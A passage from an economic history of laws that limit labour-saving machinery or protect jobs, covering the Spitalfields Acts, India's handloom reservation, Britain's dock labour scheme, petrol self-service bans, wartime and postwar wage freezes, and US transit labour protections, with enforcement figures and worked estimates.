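The government had failed to enforce the gig mill act, but it acted quickly to protect the machines. In early 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, where the maximum penalty had been fourteen years' transportation. The government also sent some 12,000 troops to the disturbed counties. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men for the murder, the Rawfolds attack and a series of robberies.

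According to figures that croppers gathered for a petition in 1817, the number of gig mills in Yorkshire had grown from 5 to 72 since 1806, and the number of machine-driven shears from about 100 to 1,462. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only part-time work, leaving fewer than a quarter in full work. The machines were not responsible for all of the lost work, because a post-war slump was hurting every trade.

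Violence could delay a machine in one place for some years, with much the same result as a town ban. In 1831 a crowd in Coventry, then the centre of English ribbon weaving, burned a small factory that was trying out steam-powered ribbon looms. The weavers felt so strongly that the owners gave up the scheme. By 1838 Congleton, Leek and Derby had 587 power looms at work on plain ribbon and other silks, while Coventry's steam factories were still struggling to get started.

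### The Spitalfields Acts

One group of textile workers, the silk weavers of Spitalfields in east London, did obtain a protective law that was enforced. In the 1760s they rioted over low pay and cut the cloth on the looms of masters who paid less than the agreed rates. In 1773 Parliament told the magistrates of London, Westminster and Middlesex to fix the weavers' rates, and masters who paid more or less faced a £50 fine. Parliament extended the law to cloth that mixed silk with other materials in 1792, and to women weavers in 1811.

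In practice committees of masters and journeymen usually agreed a detailed price list and the magistrates approved it. Detection was easy, because every weaver knew the list and had a reason to report an underpayment. Suppose that a master with ten journeymen tried to pay each of them 3s. a week too little. He would gain

G = 10 × 3 × 52 = 1,560s., or £78 a year

Two convictions in a year would cost him £100, and any one of ten aggrieved men could bring a complaint.

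The acts also discouraged machinery without mentioning it. The list set a price for each yard of cloth, so a master who bought a loom that doubled a weaver's output still paid the same for every yard, and the weaver kept the gain. Employers complained about this when they petitioned for repeal in 1823. Officials could enforce the list without finding the loom or deciding whether it was a banned type.

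Their main complaint was that the law drove silk weaving out of London. It applied only in and around the capital, and masters elsewhere paid much less. The act was meant to stop London masters from giving out work beyond the district, so those who wanted cheaper labour had to move their business or lose orders to rivals in Essex, Norwich, Macclesfield and Manchester. When trade was slack, provincial masters could cut their rates to win orders, while London masters had to leave looms idle.

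The claim is probably right about the direction of the effect, and several cheaper kinds of silk did leave London in these years, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Coventry had been weaving ribbons and Macclesfield working silk for decades before 1773. Rents and food were cheaper there, and the northern towns had water power and a workforce used to textile mills, so some of the work would have moved without the acts.

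Parliament repealed the Spitalfields Acts in 1824, after David Ricardo and other economists had supported the employers' case. Pay rates then fell and work continued to leave Spitalfields, which suggests that the acts were not the main reason weaving had been moving away. The repeal is not a clean test either, because in 1826 the government also ended a sixty-year ban on imported silk cloth, and French silks came in at a duty of about 30 per cent.

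The import ban had also protected the London weavers. For most of the fifty years the acts lasted, their masters could lose business to Macclesfield but, apart from smuggling, not to Lyon. The ribbon weavers of Augsburg had won a similar ban from two emperors, but their masters were competing with Basel, whose traders could still sell at Frankfurt.

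## Laws limiting machines and reserving work since 1933

In 1933 American cotton mill owners asked for a legal limit on their own machines because the Depression had left them able to make far more cloth than they could sell. The National Industrial Recovery Act, which Congress passed that June, allowed an industry to draft a code of fair competition that became law once the president approved it. Franklin Roosevelt approved the cotton textile code on 9 July. It limited spinning and weaving machinery to 80 hours a week, enough for two 40-hour shifts. A mill that had been running day and night, six days a week, had to cut its weekly machine hours from 144 to 80, or by 44 per cent.

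Roosevelt's first approval was due to lapse after four months unless he renewed it. The mill owners asked him to drop that condition, as Roosevelt (1933) records in *Executive Order 6206-A*, and he gave final approval a week later. *Codes of Fair Competition* (1934), published by the National Recovery Administration, the agency that ran the codes, includes orders setting further temporary limits on machine hours for makers of wide bed sheeting. According to the agency, the makers of mercerised yarn, a glossy treated cotton, had complied with the code from the start. An amendment brought their machinery under the 80-hour limit too.

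The mill owners had good reason to obey the limit, because an industry with too many machines earns more when every mill produces less. The code gave them a legal cartel. Each mill could still have gained by secretly running a third shift while its rivals stood idle, but a mill working at midnight was hard to hide. The code did not limit how many looms an owner could assign to each weaver, and anger at rising loom assignments, known as the "stretch-out", helped to cause the national textile strike of September 1934. The Supreme Court struck down the codes in May 1935. Because they had also set minimum wages and a 40-hour week, it is hard to isolate the machine limit's effect on jobs.

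### India's reserved cloth

Since 1950 the Indian government has reserved certain kinds of cloth for hand weavers. It first did so through general controls on textiles and essential goods, which opponents repeatedly challenged in court. The Parliament of India's *The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985* (1985) put the policy in its own law, which took effect in March 1986. The government can reserve any article for handlooms, and power loom owners then have three months to stop making it. According to the bill's statement of reasons, handlooms had "inherent technological constraints" and could not compete in an open market. In August 2025 the list of reserved articles had 11 entries, each with technical specifications, according to a minister's answer in the Lok Sabha's *Status of Institutional Credit* (2025).

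State and central government inspectors can enter a workshop, examine its records and seize both the cloth and the loom. Until June 2026 an owner who broke the rule risked up to six months in prison, a fine of up to 5,000 rupees per loom, or both. Ministers gave the Parliament of India the following counts for 2005–06 and 2012–13, and the Lokmat Times reported those for the latest period from a ministerial reply. Most of the cases are first information reports, which Indian police use to open an investigation.

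| Period | Power looms inspected | Cases | Inspections per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 193,615 | 33 | 5,867 |
| 2012–13 | 249,344 | 72 | 3,463 |
| Three years and part of a fourth, to February 2022 | 1,114,667 | 218 | 5,113 |

Inspectors visited many looms, about one in ten in 2012–13. Technical Textiles' *Powerloom Sector in India's Textiles* reports that a 2013 survey counted 2,486,418 power looms in 385,596 workshops. The inspectors may have found so few violations because almost everyone obeyed the law, but they may also have missed most violations, and there are signs that they did. A report to the Assam Legislative Assembly describes efforts to stop cheap power-loom copies of the gamocha, the state's traditional cotton towel, from coming in from other states.

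Suppose that one power loom in a hundred was weaving reserved cloth in 2012–13. That would be 24,864 looms, and 72 cases would give each a risk of one in 345 that year. At the maximum fine of 5,000 rupees, the expected fine was

p × F = 5,000 ÷ 345 ≈ 14 rupees per loom per year

Prison and the loss of the loom would raise F, though courts may let an owner keep the loom. In June 2026 Parliament increased the maximum fine to 25,000 rupees, set a minimum of 10,000 and halved the maximum prison term. If the detection rate stays the same, the new maximum fine raises the expected fine to about 72 rupees.

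The government also planned to inspect 1,734,516 looms in 2023–24, according to its monitoring and evaluation office (DMEO, 2023). That is more than five times the yearly average for the three years to 2021, when inspectors covered 971,163 looms in total (Bhanushali, 2021, *Central and State Implementing Agencies conducted inspection of 971163 powerlooms*). The 2023–24 budget for protecting handlooms was 70 million rupees, or about 40 rupees per targeted loom, which can hardly pay for more than a brief look at each one.

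Cheap yarn may also have reached the power looms. The government taxed yarn wound in hanks, the form handloom weavers use, at a lower rate. In 1990 it commissioned a study (Narayana 2014) of how this yarn was being diverted to power looms.

The act did not stop power looms from taking over most of the market. Their share of India's cloth grew from 47 per cent in 1980–81 to 75 per cent some time after 1995, while the handlooms' share fell from 24 to 17 per cent. These figures come from the act's opponents in a court case published on Indian Kanoon. The act reserved only some kinds of cloth, so a falling share of all cloth does not prove that it failed. In 1984 the government said that reservation had helped handlooms considerably, but did not estimate by how much. Handloom weavers also had cheap credit and subsidised yarn, and India still had 2.82 million handlooms at the last census, in 2019–20,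 according to the Press Information Bureau.

Many scholars blamed government policy for the spread of power looms. Roy (1998), in *Development or Distortion*, disputes this and attributes the spread partly to a plentiful supply of low-skilled workers. If Roy is right, stricter enforcement would have hurt another group of poor workers, those who ran the power looms. By 2013 power looms employed 4.4 million people, and state officials in weaving districts may well have been reluctant to close the workshops.

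The Supreme Court of India (1993) upheld the reservations, reasoning that village weavers had no other work and that even excluding power looms completely would be reasonable.

### Britain's registered dockers

British port employers used to hire dockers by the day or half day. The National Dock Labour Scheme of 1947 replaced this with a register, and only registered men could do dock work in the ports it covered. The law bound employers and dockers in over 80 ports (National Maritime Museum Cornwall, *Cornish Dockers*, 2016). Employers and the union had equal numbers on the boards that ran the register.

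An employer could not dismiss a registered docker simply for lack of work. The docker moved to an "unattached register" and was paid from a levy on the port employers. In 1972 a committee led by the port chairman Lord Aldington and the union leader Jack Jones replaced this arrangement. Employers now had to share out the surplus men and pay them full wages. The employers had wanted the government either to end the scheme or to make ports outside it help pay the levy. The Spectator (1974) called the second proposal unfair to those ports.

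Shippers could legally avoid these costs by using a port outside the scheme. Felixstowe, which had been too small to include in 1947, became a major container port. The scheme ports' share of Britain's foreign trade by weight fell from 88 per cent in 1965 to 62 per cent in 1987, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament. Those totals include oil, which needs few dockers. Without fuel, the share fell from 92 per cent in 1967 to 70 per cent in 1987.

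It is much less clear that the scheme caused the shift. Trade was moving towards Europe, which favoured ports on the south and east coasts, and the older ports were often far up rivers that large container ships could not easily use. *State Intervention, Employment Regulation and Port Performance* examines the employers' claim that the scheme was the main reason British ports did badly against their European rivals. In Hansard (1987) a transport minister said that it was "impossible to gauge" how much the scheme had contributed. Eighteen months later, while the government was abolishing the scheme, an employment minister told the Commons that its restrictions had cost Southampton business and jobs.

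The same minister's figures in Hansard (1989) show that the number of registered dockers fell by 87 per cent, from 71,846 in 1959 to 9,319 in May 1989. The scheme protected the men on the register but could not preserve their jobs for the next generation. Howson (2004), in a thesis on the Port of London, notes that containers had greatly reduced the number of men needed to handle cargo. Employers cut the workforce mainly by paying men to leave. Between 1983 and 1987 the number of dockers in ports outside the scheme rose by 10 per cent to 3,900.

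These figures allow a rough test of whether the scheme ports were overstaffed. In the late 1980s they had about 70 per cent of the dockers (9,319 of 13,219) and about 70 per cent of the non-fuel traffic, so tonnes per docker were about the same inside and outside the scheme. The comparison ignores differences in cargo, and a tonne of grain takes less work to unload than a tonne of boxed goods. Even so, it does not suggest that men in the scheme ports were much less productive.

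By January 1992, after the scheme was abolished, the ports it had covered had cut their dockers by half, according to Hansard (1992), and some reported productivity gains of 50 to 100 per cent. The scheme may therefore have been keeping up to about 4,700 men in work at the end, although a recession and further mechanisation account for some of the cuts. The other ports also had to change their working practices, which they had probably felt little pressure to do while their main rivals were tied to the scheme.

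Ministers expected the scheme to continue as dockers retired, because their replacements would have the same rights. Papers published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation show that ministers expected abolition to cause a strike of two or three weeks. Parliament ended the scheme in July 1989, and the national dock strike that followed collapsed within weeks.

### Petrol pumps in New Jersey and Oregon

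New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and Oregon did so in 1951. The New Jersey ban came after a small station let drivers fill their own tanks at a lower price. Larger stations asked for a ban, citing safety and jobs, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026).

New Jersey Department of Labor regulations require an attendant whenever a filling station is open and allow only attendants to dispense fuel. Another part of the department's rules exempts diesel and pumps that a company keeps for its own staff. An operator pays $50 to $250 for a first offence and up to $500 for each later one. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Penalties for violations; Retail Gasoline Dispensing Safety Account; established* (2023), each day a station operates in breach is a separate offence, and the state labor commissioner collects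 the money.

Petrol stations have largely obeyed bans on self-service. *Customer-Employee Substitution* (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017) uses census returns to show that, from 1977 to 1992, under 5 per cent of pumps were self-service in places with a ban, against 70 per cent elsewhere. Some of the exceptions may have been reporting errors or stations serving private fleets.

Basker and colleagues also estimated how many attendants self-service replaced. They calculated that an attendant who did nothing but fill cars would sell 278,460 gallons a year, assuming four minutes per car, an average purchase of 10.5 gallons and a 34-hour week. They compared each station's employment with the gallons it sold at each type of pump, allowing for repair shops, convenience stores and other differences between stations. In their preferred estimate, a station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed four attendants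 with full service and three with self-service.

The Knee Regulatory Research Center reports an estimate that New Jersey has about 7,000 attendants. If self-service would replace a quarter of them, the ban protects about 1,750 jobs. The number is probably higher today, because Basker's figures come from years when most drivers still paid a person, and card readers on the pumps now allow a station to sell petrol with nobody on duty.

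The fines are large enough to deter a station from breaking the law. An attendant working 34 hours a week at $16 an hour earns about $28,300 a year, or $78 a day. A station that cut one attendant by letting customers fill their own tanks would save $78 a day, but after a first conviction it could owe $500 a day. Breaking the law again would save money only if the daily chance of punishment were below 16 per cent (78 ÷ 500), which is an optimistic estimate when every passing driver can see the offence.

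Johnson and Romeo (2000), in *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market*, estimated that bans on self-service gasoline raised stations' margins by 3 to 5 cents a gallon and slowed the spread of stations with convenience stores. They also found that the bans did little to protect small stations, although supporters had said this was one of the aims.

*Self-service bans and gasoline prices* (Melo, 2024) uses a better natural experiment. From January 2018 Oregon allowed self-service in counties with fewer than 40,000 people. Melo compared daily prices there with prices in the larger counties, before and after the change, and found that prices in the smaller counties fell by an average of 4.4 cents a gallon relative to the larger ones. This estimate could be slightly low if stations across the county line also cut their prices to keep customers. A New Jersey trade official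 had promised savings of 15 cents or more. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Melo expects a larger fall in cities, where wages are higher.

At 4.4 cents a gallon, customers of the 700,000-gallon station pay

700,000 × $0.044 = $30,800 a year

to keep the fourth attendant, slightly more than the attendant's wage of $28,300. If modern pumps could replace two attendants, the cost per job would be half as much. Some of the extra money also pays for a service, since drivers who fill their own tanks are doing the attendant's work for nothing. Nationwide, drivers who chose full service in 1982 paid about 11 cents a gallon extra in 1992 dollars. Drivers who would have chosen it anyway may therefore be better off under a ban. Scott (2007), in *Fill'er Up*, concluded that the two bans made good sense.

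Oregon ended its 72-year ban on self-service gas on 4 August 2023 (Fortune, 2023), when stations were short of workers. Legislators had discussed in hearings how hard it was for owners to find attendants, and a fuel trade group said that some stations could not open because they lacked staff, according to KERO's *All of Oregon can now pump their own gas*. The Oregon Legislature's summary of the bill says that stations still had to offer an attendant and charge the same price either way, though 20 rural counties allow stations with no staff at the pumps. New Jersey still bans self-service.

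### Why the petrol bans held

Much of the difference from India arises because it is easy to see who is holding the nozzle at a petrol station. An Indian inspector who finds a power loom weaving ordinary shirting learns little about what it made the week before, and once the cloth reaches a shop, he may need an expert to tell which kind of loom made it. When a member of the Lok Sabha asked in 2025 how the government stopped traders from selling power-loom copies as handloom cloth, the minister listed the inspections but gave no results.

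The dock scheme lost ground because cargo could lawfully go elsewhere. Visibility cannot explain its decline, since everyone could see who was unloading a ship and employers largely kept to the register. Sellers of loom-made ribbon had likewise moved to towns without a ban. Petrol customers have much less choice, because few will drive to another state to save 4 cents a gallon. New Jersey also had lower petrol taxes than its neighbours for decades, so drivers from those states tended to cross the border to buy there.

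A town's ban should be weaker than a state's because the next town is close. Basker and colleagues list bans in four Massachusetts towns and in Huntington, New York, as well as two other places in New York that repealed theirs in the late 1980s. These cases fit that expectation but are too few to prove it.

India's law covers the whole country, so no competitor in India could legally undercut the handloom weavers. But the states did much of the inspecting, which weakened enforcement. Maharashtra and Gujarat have some of the largest concentrations of power looms. If their inspectors had shut down workshops copying Assam's towels, those two states would have lost jobs, and the benefit would have gone to weavers 2,000 kilometres away.

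The number of places to watch matters mainly when breaches are hidden. India's workshops averaged about six looms each, so inspectors would have needed to visit very often to catch owners breaking the law. New Jersey's officials can rely on drivers and competing stations to notice breaches.

But good compliance does not guarantee that a ban will last. In 1968, 23 American states had bans on self-service petrol. The bans cost almost nothing while hardly anyone wanted self-service, which only one per cent of stations offered in 1969. Then the oil shocks of 1974 and 1979 raised prices, drivers looked for cheaper petrol, and by 1992 all of these states except New Jersey and Oregon had dropped their bans.

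New Jersey's ban has probably survived partly because it is cheap. Its cost of 4.4 cents a gallon is about 1.5 per cent of a $3 price, which drivers will put up with, and many residents like having someone fill the tank. Petrol stations have also had little to gain from evading the ban, because a self-service pump still needs a customer to stand at it for a few minutes. Containers and power looms saved far more labour, so obeying limits on them cost port employers and weaving firms more each year than the ban cost New Jersey's stations.

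## National wage freezes, 1942–1979

American manufacturing wage rates rose 17 per cent between January 1941 and October 1942, and consumer prices rose 18 per cent, as war orders put the unemployed of the 1930s back to work. Congress responded with a national wage cap. The Netherlands and Britain capped pay after the war, and the United States did so again in 1971. These governments could use payroll records and income taxes, which Edward III's justices had lacked, and some had unions that agreed to help.

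### The Little Steel formula

Franklin Roosevelt created the National War Labor Board in January 1942 to settle industrial disputes, after union and business leaders had promised to avoid strikes and lockouts during the war. Employers, unions and the public each had four members. At first the Board could limit raises only in the disputes brought to it, and employers short of workers kept offering higher pay. In October 1942 Congress banned employers from paying, and workers from accepting, any raise that broke the government's rules, and Roosevelt made the Board responsible for approving raises.

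The Board's main rule came from a dispute at four steel companies, nicknamed Little Steel because they were smaller than US Steel. The cost of living had risen by about 15 per cent between January 1941 and May 1942, so the Board let each group of workers have general raises of up to 15 per cent over its January 1941 pay. Take a group that had averaged 80 cents an hour at that date. Fifteen per cent of 80 cents is 12 cents. If the group had already received a general raise of 7 cents, it could have another

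12 − 7 = 5 cents an hour

A group that had already received 12 cents got nothing more under the formula, however much prices rose later.

From May 1943 the Board also set "brackets", which were rates for key jobs in each local labour market, often about 10 per cent below the local average. Vickers and Ziebarth (2021), in *The Effects of the National War Labor Board on Labor Income Inequality*, call the bracket a soft maximum. Employers could raise pay up to the bracket but did not have to, and workers who already earned more kept their wage but could not normally get a raise. Employers could also raise anyone's pay to 50 cents an hour without the Board's approval, and they could still give individuals promotions and merit increases.

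### Tax penalties and 300 inspectors

The main penalty for an illegal raise was a higher tax bill, because the government could refuse to let the employer deduct the entire wage as a business expense, not only the illegal part. *Problems and Policies of Dispute Settlement and Wage Stabilization* (Chalmers and Derber, 1950), an official history by former Board staff, gives the example of an employer who overpaid 100 workers by 5 cents an hour for 16 weeks. If we assume a legal wage of $1 an hour and a 48-hour week, the illegal raise came to $3,840 and the total wage bill to $80,640. At the wartime corporate tax rate of 40 per cent, losing the deduction would cost the employer $32,256, more than eight times the raise.

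The Board thought the full penalty ruinous and hardly ever imposed it. It obtained power to reduce the penalty, and by the end of the war it had penalised 6,903 employers and disallowed about $19 million in deductions. The average employer lost about $2,750 in deductions and so paid about $1,100 in extra tax. Nobody went to court on criminal charges, although the law allowed a year in prison. Workers who had accepted an illegal raise at most lost it. Chalmers and Derber think much of the deterrence came from uncertainty, because an employer could never be sure of lenient treatment. In at least 90 per cent of cases, the employer admitted the breach and accepted the penalty.

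The Board's members disliked enforcement. On 9 April 1943 they agreed to borrow inspectors from the office that enforced the minimum wage. Eleven days later, a member representing employers complained that inspectors who had spent years checking whether firms paid enough would now check whether they paid too much. The members cancelled the plan unanimously, then restored it two days later by seven votes to five. The number of inspectors peaked at just over 300, for a country of more than 130 million people. Medieval England, with far fewer people, had appointed more than twice as many justices of labourers.

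Disputes took up much of the Board's time. The encyclopedia entry *National War Labor Board, World War II* reports that the Board's 2,613 full-time staff received 20,692 cases and disposed of 17,650, which affected 12.2 million workers. Employers who wanted to raise pay voluntarily could wait months for an answer, and some raised it first and sought approval afterwards.

Enforcement went best where unions and leading employers wanted the cap. Detroit's small tool and die shops, which made the tools for war production, were poaching skilled workers from the car companies. In late 1942 the Board set a maximum wage rate for each job. The car workers' union had asked for the caps, and the big firms helped find violators. Within a year two inspectors had checked nearly every shop, and poaching had almost stopped.

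In construction, local rates were so confused that enforcement lawyers were sometimes unsure what the legal wage was, and the building unions had little interest in restraint. Time magazine reported that the industry's own wage board had let some building wages rise more than 60 per cent above January 1941 levels, when the formula allowed 15 per cent.

### Pay scales and pay packets

The National War Labor Board's *Wartime Relationship of Wages to the Cost of Living* (1945) compares several measures of manufacturing pay. Its cost-of-living figures include an allowance for hidden price rises, such as those caused by the disappearance of cheap goods.

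| Rise in | January 1941 to October 1942 | October 1942 to October 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled wage rates | 15.0% | 3.2% |
| Hourly earnings without overtime | 26.4% | 13.9% |
| Weekly earnings | 46.0% | 20.8% |
| Cost of living | 20.5% | 7.5% |

Official pay scales almost stopped rising, but hourly earnings grew more than four times as fast. Much of the difference did not undermine the policy, because it came from people moving into better-paid war industries, working night shifts and earning more under piece rates. But employers could also get around the freeze by promoting a machinist to a higher grade and leaving him at the same machine. Chalmers and Derber describe this as the favourite method of large firms. It was hard to prove. At a naval arsenal near Detroit, inspectors spent months comparing hundreds of workers' real duties with their job titles, and had to settle for a sample.

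The cap still seems to have slowed pay. Using a measure that leaves out most job changes, Chalmers and Derber report that wage rates rose by 17 per cent in the 21 months before October 1942 and by 13.9 per cent in the 34 months after it. Annual growth thus fell from about 9.4 to 4.7 per cent, even as the labour market tightened. This comparison cannot separate the cap's effect from those of price controls, rationing and the unions' no-strike promise, which also restrained pay. The historian Hugh Rockoff took the small number of enforcement cases under price control as a sign of obedience, but such counts are as ambiguous here as in medieval England.

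The government loosened the cap within days of Japan's surrender in August 1945. Employers could now raise pay freely if they did not use the raise to justify higher prices. Large strikes followed, wage limits gave way in February 1946, and price control collapsed that June. Vickers and Ziebarth cite an economist's claim that manufacturing wages rose twice as much in the 14 months of the Board's successor as during the Board's whole existence. On the 13.9 per cent measure, that would be a rise of nearly 30 per cent, which is hard to believe. The claim is more plausible for scheduled rates, since the formula had held those down most.

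### Health insurance as a raise

American employers got round the wage freeze with health insurance, as medieval lords had with extra food and drink. The Board did not count employer-paid premiums as wages, according to an economic history by the Richmond Fed, one of the regional US central banks. A firm that had used up its 15 per cent could therefore still offer workers more than rival firms did. The Board also approved some paid holidays and shift premiums, until the government's stabilisation director restricted these "fringe" increases in early 1945. Wage statistics leave out insurance premiums, so they understate how fast pay grew under the cap.

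By 1957 more than three-quarters of Americans had health insurance, most of them through an employer. Coverage kept growing after the wage cap, a popular explanation for its spread, ended in 1946. In 1954 the tax authorities ruled that employees owed no income tax on the premiums their employers paid. *The Importance of Group Coverage*, which uses surveys from 1953 and 1958, finds that the ruling increased group insurance, particularly among union members.

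Klein (2020), in *The Politics of Economy Security*, objects to both explanations. She argues that the New Deal of the 1930s had already led unions to seek health benefits, and that they first wanted non-profit schemes independent of employers and insurance companies. This explains why workers wanted health cover, but not why employers ended up buying it. The wage cap probably mattered most in that decision, because it gave firms a reason to compete for workers by paying premiums during the war, and the tax rule later made the arrangement cheap to keep.

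### Did the cap make pay more equal?

Goldin and Margo (1992), in *The Great Compression*, found that the wage gap between high- and low-paid men narrowed sharply in the 1940s. In 1940, a man at the 90th percentile of wages earned 4.3 times as much as a man at the 10th. By 1950, the ratio had fallen to 2.9 (a drop in the log wage gap from 1.45 to 1.06). They gave the National War Labor Board part of the credit but attributed much of the change to higher demand for unskilled workers.

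The brackets may have narrowed wage inequality, since they let low wages rise and froze high ones. Vickers and Ziebarth (2024), in *The Labor Earnings Distribution During and After World War II*, calculated an upper limit on this effect by assuming that everyone below a bracket received a raise up to it and that nobody above it received any raise. On that assumption, the brackets would have cut the 90–10 gap by 0.34 between 1939 and 1945. But inequality among people in the same occupation and area was only slightly lower in 1949 than in 1939, so most of any such narrowing had disappeared within four years. The size of the reversal is uncertain because up to 30 per cent of the earnings entries in the 1950 census data may be wrong.

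Their earlier study compared places where the bracket was high relative to local pay with places where it was low. A high bracket allowed employers to raise the lowest wages further but did not require them to, and low-paid workers fell further behind in those places, a difference that was visible until 1970. This makes the brackets a poor explanation for the compression as a whole. In the published version of the later work, *Can the Great Compression Be Explained by Wartime Wage Controls?*, Vickers and Ziebarth conclude that the controls may explain much of the narrowing between regions but little of it between occupations.

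### Dutch black wages

The Dutch government controlled pay for far longer. From 1945 a board of government mediators had to approve every collective agreement, and an employer who paid more than the approved rate broke the law. Unions accepted this for years because the country had to rebuild and export, and because they helped set the limits through the Foundation of Labour, which they ran jointly with employers.

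By the early 1960s unemployment was below 1 per cent, and Dutch employers were short of workers, as English farmers had been after the plague. Many paid "black wages", illegal sums above the approved rate, and some workers near the border took better-paid jobs in Germany. Firms that obeyed the rules lost staff to firms that did not, and union leaders had to defend the pay limit while employers offered their members more.

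The system broke down in 1963 and 1964, when unions and employers agreed increases far above the old limits. Wages rose by about 15 per cent in 1964. Economists usually judge the system's earlier effect on wages by comparing the Netherlands with its neighbours. By the end of the 1950s, Dutch labour costs were well below German and Belgian ones, though the comparison is rough because the countries' industries differed. Even mild restraint could have produced such a gap over time, since slowing pay growth by 1 percentage point a year leaves wages about 16 per cent lower after 18 years than they would otherwise have been.

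### British incomes policies and catch-up

British governments restrained pay in some form for most of the years from 1965 to 1979. Harold Wilson's Labour government froze it for six months from July 1966 and allowed only exceptional raises for the next six. Edward Heath's Conservatives froze it again in November 1972. In the last stage of Heath's policy, once prices had risen 7 per cent, workers could receive an extra 40p a week for each further percentage point. Ministers expected few of these payments, but oil prices rose sharply, and by the end of 1974 the payments had reached £4.40 a week.

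Labour returned to power in 1974 and ended the legal controls, and earnings rose by more than a quarter in the year to mid-1975. The unions then agreed to limit raises to £6 a week, with nothing for people who earned over £8,500 a year. The flat sum favoured the low-paid, because £6 was a 15 per cent raise for someone on £40 a week and 7.5 per cent for someone on £80. Inflation fell from 27 per cent in August 1975 to under 10 per cent in early 1978.

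Skilled workers resented the shrinking gap between their pay and everyone else's. In 1977 toolmakers at the car maker British Leyland went on strike over it, against the wishes of their union. When the government asked for a 5 per cent limit on pay rises in 1978, the unions refused. Ford workers went on strike and won a rise of about 17 per cent, and the House of Commons voted against letting ministers punish the company. Lorry drivers and public employees went on strike that winter, and Labour lost the election in May 1979.

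Henry and Ormerod's *Incomes Policy and Wage Inflation* (1978) tested whether the policies of 1961–77 had lasting effects. They used a statistical model to predict how fast wages would have risen anyway, then looked for shortfalls while a policy was in force and for excesses after it ended. Some policies did slow wages, but the increases that followed were large enough to cancel the gains. To see what this means, suppose that pay would have grown by 10 per cent a year and a policy holds it to 5 per cent for one year. To get back to the original path, pay must rise the next year by

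1.10 × 1.10 ÷ 1.05 − 1 = 15.2 per cent

The workers recover their wage level but not the money they missed in the first year, about 4.5 per cent of a year's pay. Even a policy with complete catch-up therefore lowers employers' costs for a while.

Later re-examinations differ on how complete the catch-up was, partly because the answer depends on the model used to estimate what would have happened without controls. The years after Heath's controls are the hardest to judge. Pay would have jumped somewhat in 1974 and 1975 even without an earlier freeze, because import prices were rising so fast, and Heath's threshold payments had built part of the catch-up into the policy.

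### Nixon's phases

Richard Nixon froze American wages, prices and rents for 90 days on 15 August 1971. In Phase II, which began in November, a Pay Board of business, union and public members aimed to hold raises to 5.5 per cent, though it approved larger ones for some powerful unions. Most of its union members walked out in March 1972, and the government carried on without them. Phase III, from January 1973, relied largely on voluntary restraint. Food prices jumped, and Nixon froze prices again in June. A stricter Phase IV followed and lasted until April 1974.

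Blinder and Newton's *The 1971–1974 Controls Program and the Price Level* (1981) used a monthly measure of how much of the economy was controlled, and estimated that by February 1974 the controls had lowered prices, excluding food and energy, by 3 to 4 per cent. Prices then rose rapidly, which wiped out most or all of this reduction and accounted for much of the burst of inflation in 1974. The effect on wages seems to have been even smaller, since firms that could not raise prices mostly accepted lower profits.

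### When a delay is worth having

Defenders of these policies can accept the evidence that wages caught up afterwards. A government may need restraint for only two or three years, and a raise after the emergency can do less damage than one during it. Extra wages in 1943 would have added to demand for goods that factories had stopped making but were making again by 1947. John Kenneth Galbraith, who helped to run American price control during the war, argued that there had been no substantial evasion and that the controls had held prices down. Vickers and Ziebarth cite a separate estimate that prices would have been 30 per cent higher without them.

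This argument holds only if the pressure on pay is temporary. It does not fit the Netherlands in 1963, where labour was scarcer than when the controls began, or Nixon's controls, which coincided with government policies that increased spending. It fits Britain in 1975 better, because the government was trying to stop a wage-price spiral, but the unions stopped accepting pay limits before the government was ready to lift them.

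Union agreement clearly helped. The Detroit toolmakers, Dutch unions in the 1950s and British unions in 1975 all accepted limits that officials could not have imposed alone. Chalmers and Derber argue that many more inspectors would have provoked resistance and weakened the American programme. But union leaders could restrain wage demands only while their members believed that others were doing the same, which is why poaching, black wages and the Ford settlement did so much damage.

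Delay also shifted some of the cost to savers. During the war the American government sold savings bonds to households that had more money than goods to spend it on, and officials defended the controls partly as protecting the value of those savings. Consumer prices then rose by about 18 per cent during 1946, so $100 in bonds lost roughly $15 of its purchasing power that year.

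## Laws on dismissal and notice, 1964–2025

While the British and American governments were freezing pay, lawmakers in many countries were also making it slower or more expensive to dismiss workers. Employers can still buy any machine under these laws, but dismissing the workers it replaces costs more. An employer usually pays that cost once and saves the wages every year afterwards, so dismissal laws are better suited to delaying job losses than to preventing them.

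### Transit workers and federal grants

In 1964 the US Congress began giving cities money to improve public transport. Cities were taking over failing private bus and rail companies, and the workers risked losing their rights in the process. In Dade County, Florida, transit staff had already lost the right to bargain collectively. Some also feared that cities would spend the grants on technology that needed fewer workers.

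Under section 13(c) of the 1964 act, the Department of Labor must certify that the arrangements for staff are "fair and equitable" before the government releases a grant to a transit agency. These arrangements must protect workers against a worsening of their positions, give those who lose their jobs priority for rehiring and provide paid retraining. The department sends most applications to the local union, which can object. Because the agency cannot receive the grant without the certificate, officials can secure these terms without having to detect breaches.

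Critics said that section 13(c) kept new technology out. GAO's *Transit Labor Arrangements* (2001) tested this by surveying the 105 largest transit agencies, of which 92 replied. (GAO, the audit office of Congress, was then the General Accounting Office and is now the Government Accountability Office.) Some 85 per cent said that the rule did not affect their decisions about new technology. Only eight agencies had settled or lost claims from workers in the previous five years, and the total for each averaged $188,067. Spread over all 92 agencies, that is about $3,300 per agency per year.

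Transit managers had reason to complain about the rule, so their answers are good evidence that it was only a small burden. But 84 per cent of the agencies had more staff than five years earlier, so few needed to dismiss anyone. None of the ten technologies GAO asked about, which included passenger counters and satellite tracking, lets a vehicle run without a driver.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that the rule matters for driverless trains. No older American metro has converted to trains without staff on board. San Francisco's BART trains have run under automatic control since 1972 but keep operators aboard as a concession to labour. A union loses little by delaying certification, while the agency waits for its money. In Paris, the operator converted Line 1 to driverless trains between 2007 and 2012 and removed about 250 drivers' posts without layoffs. It moved 200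 drivers to other lines, trained 42 as control-room supervisors and stopped hiring drivers for the line.

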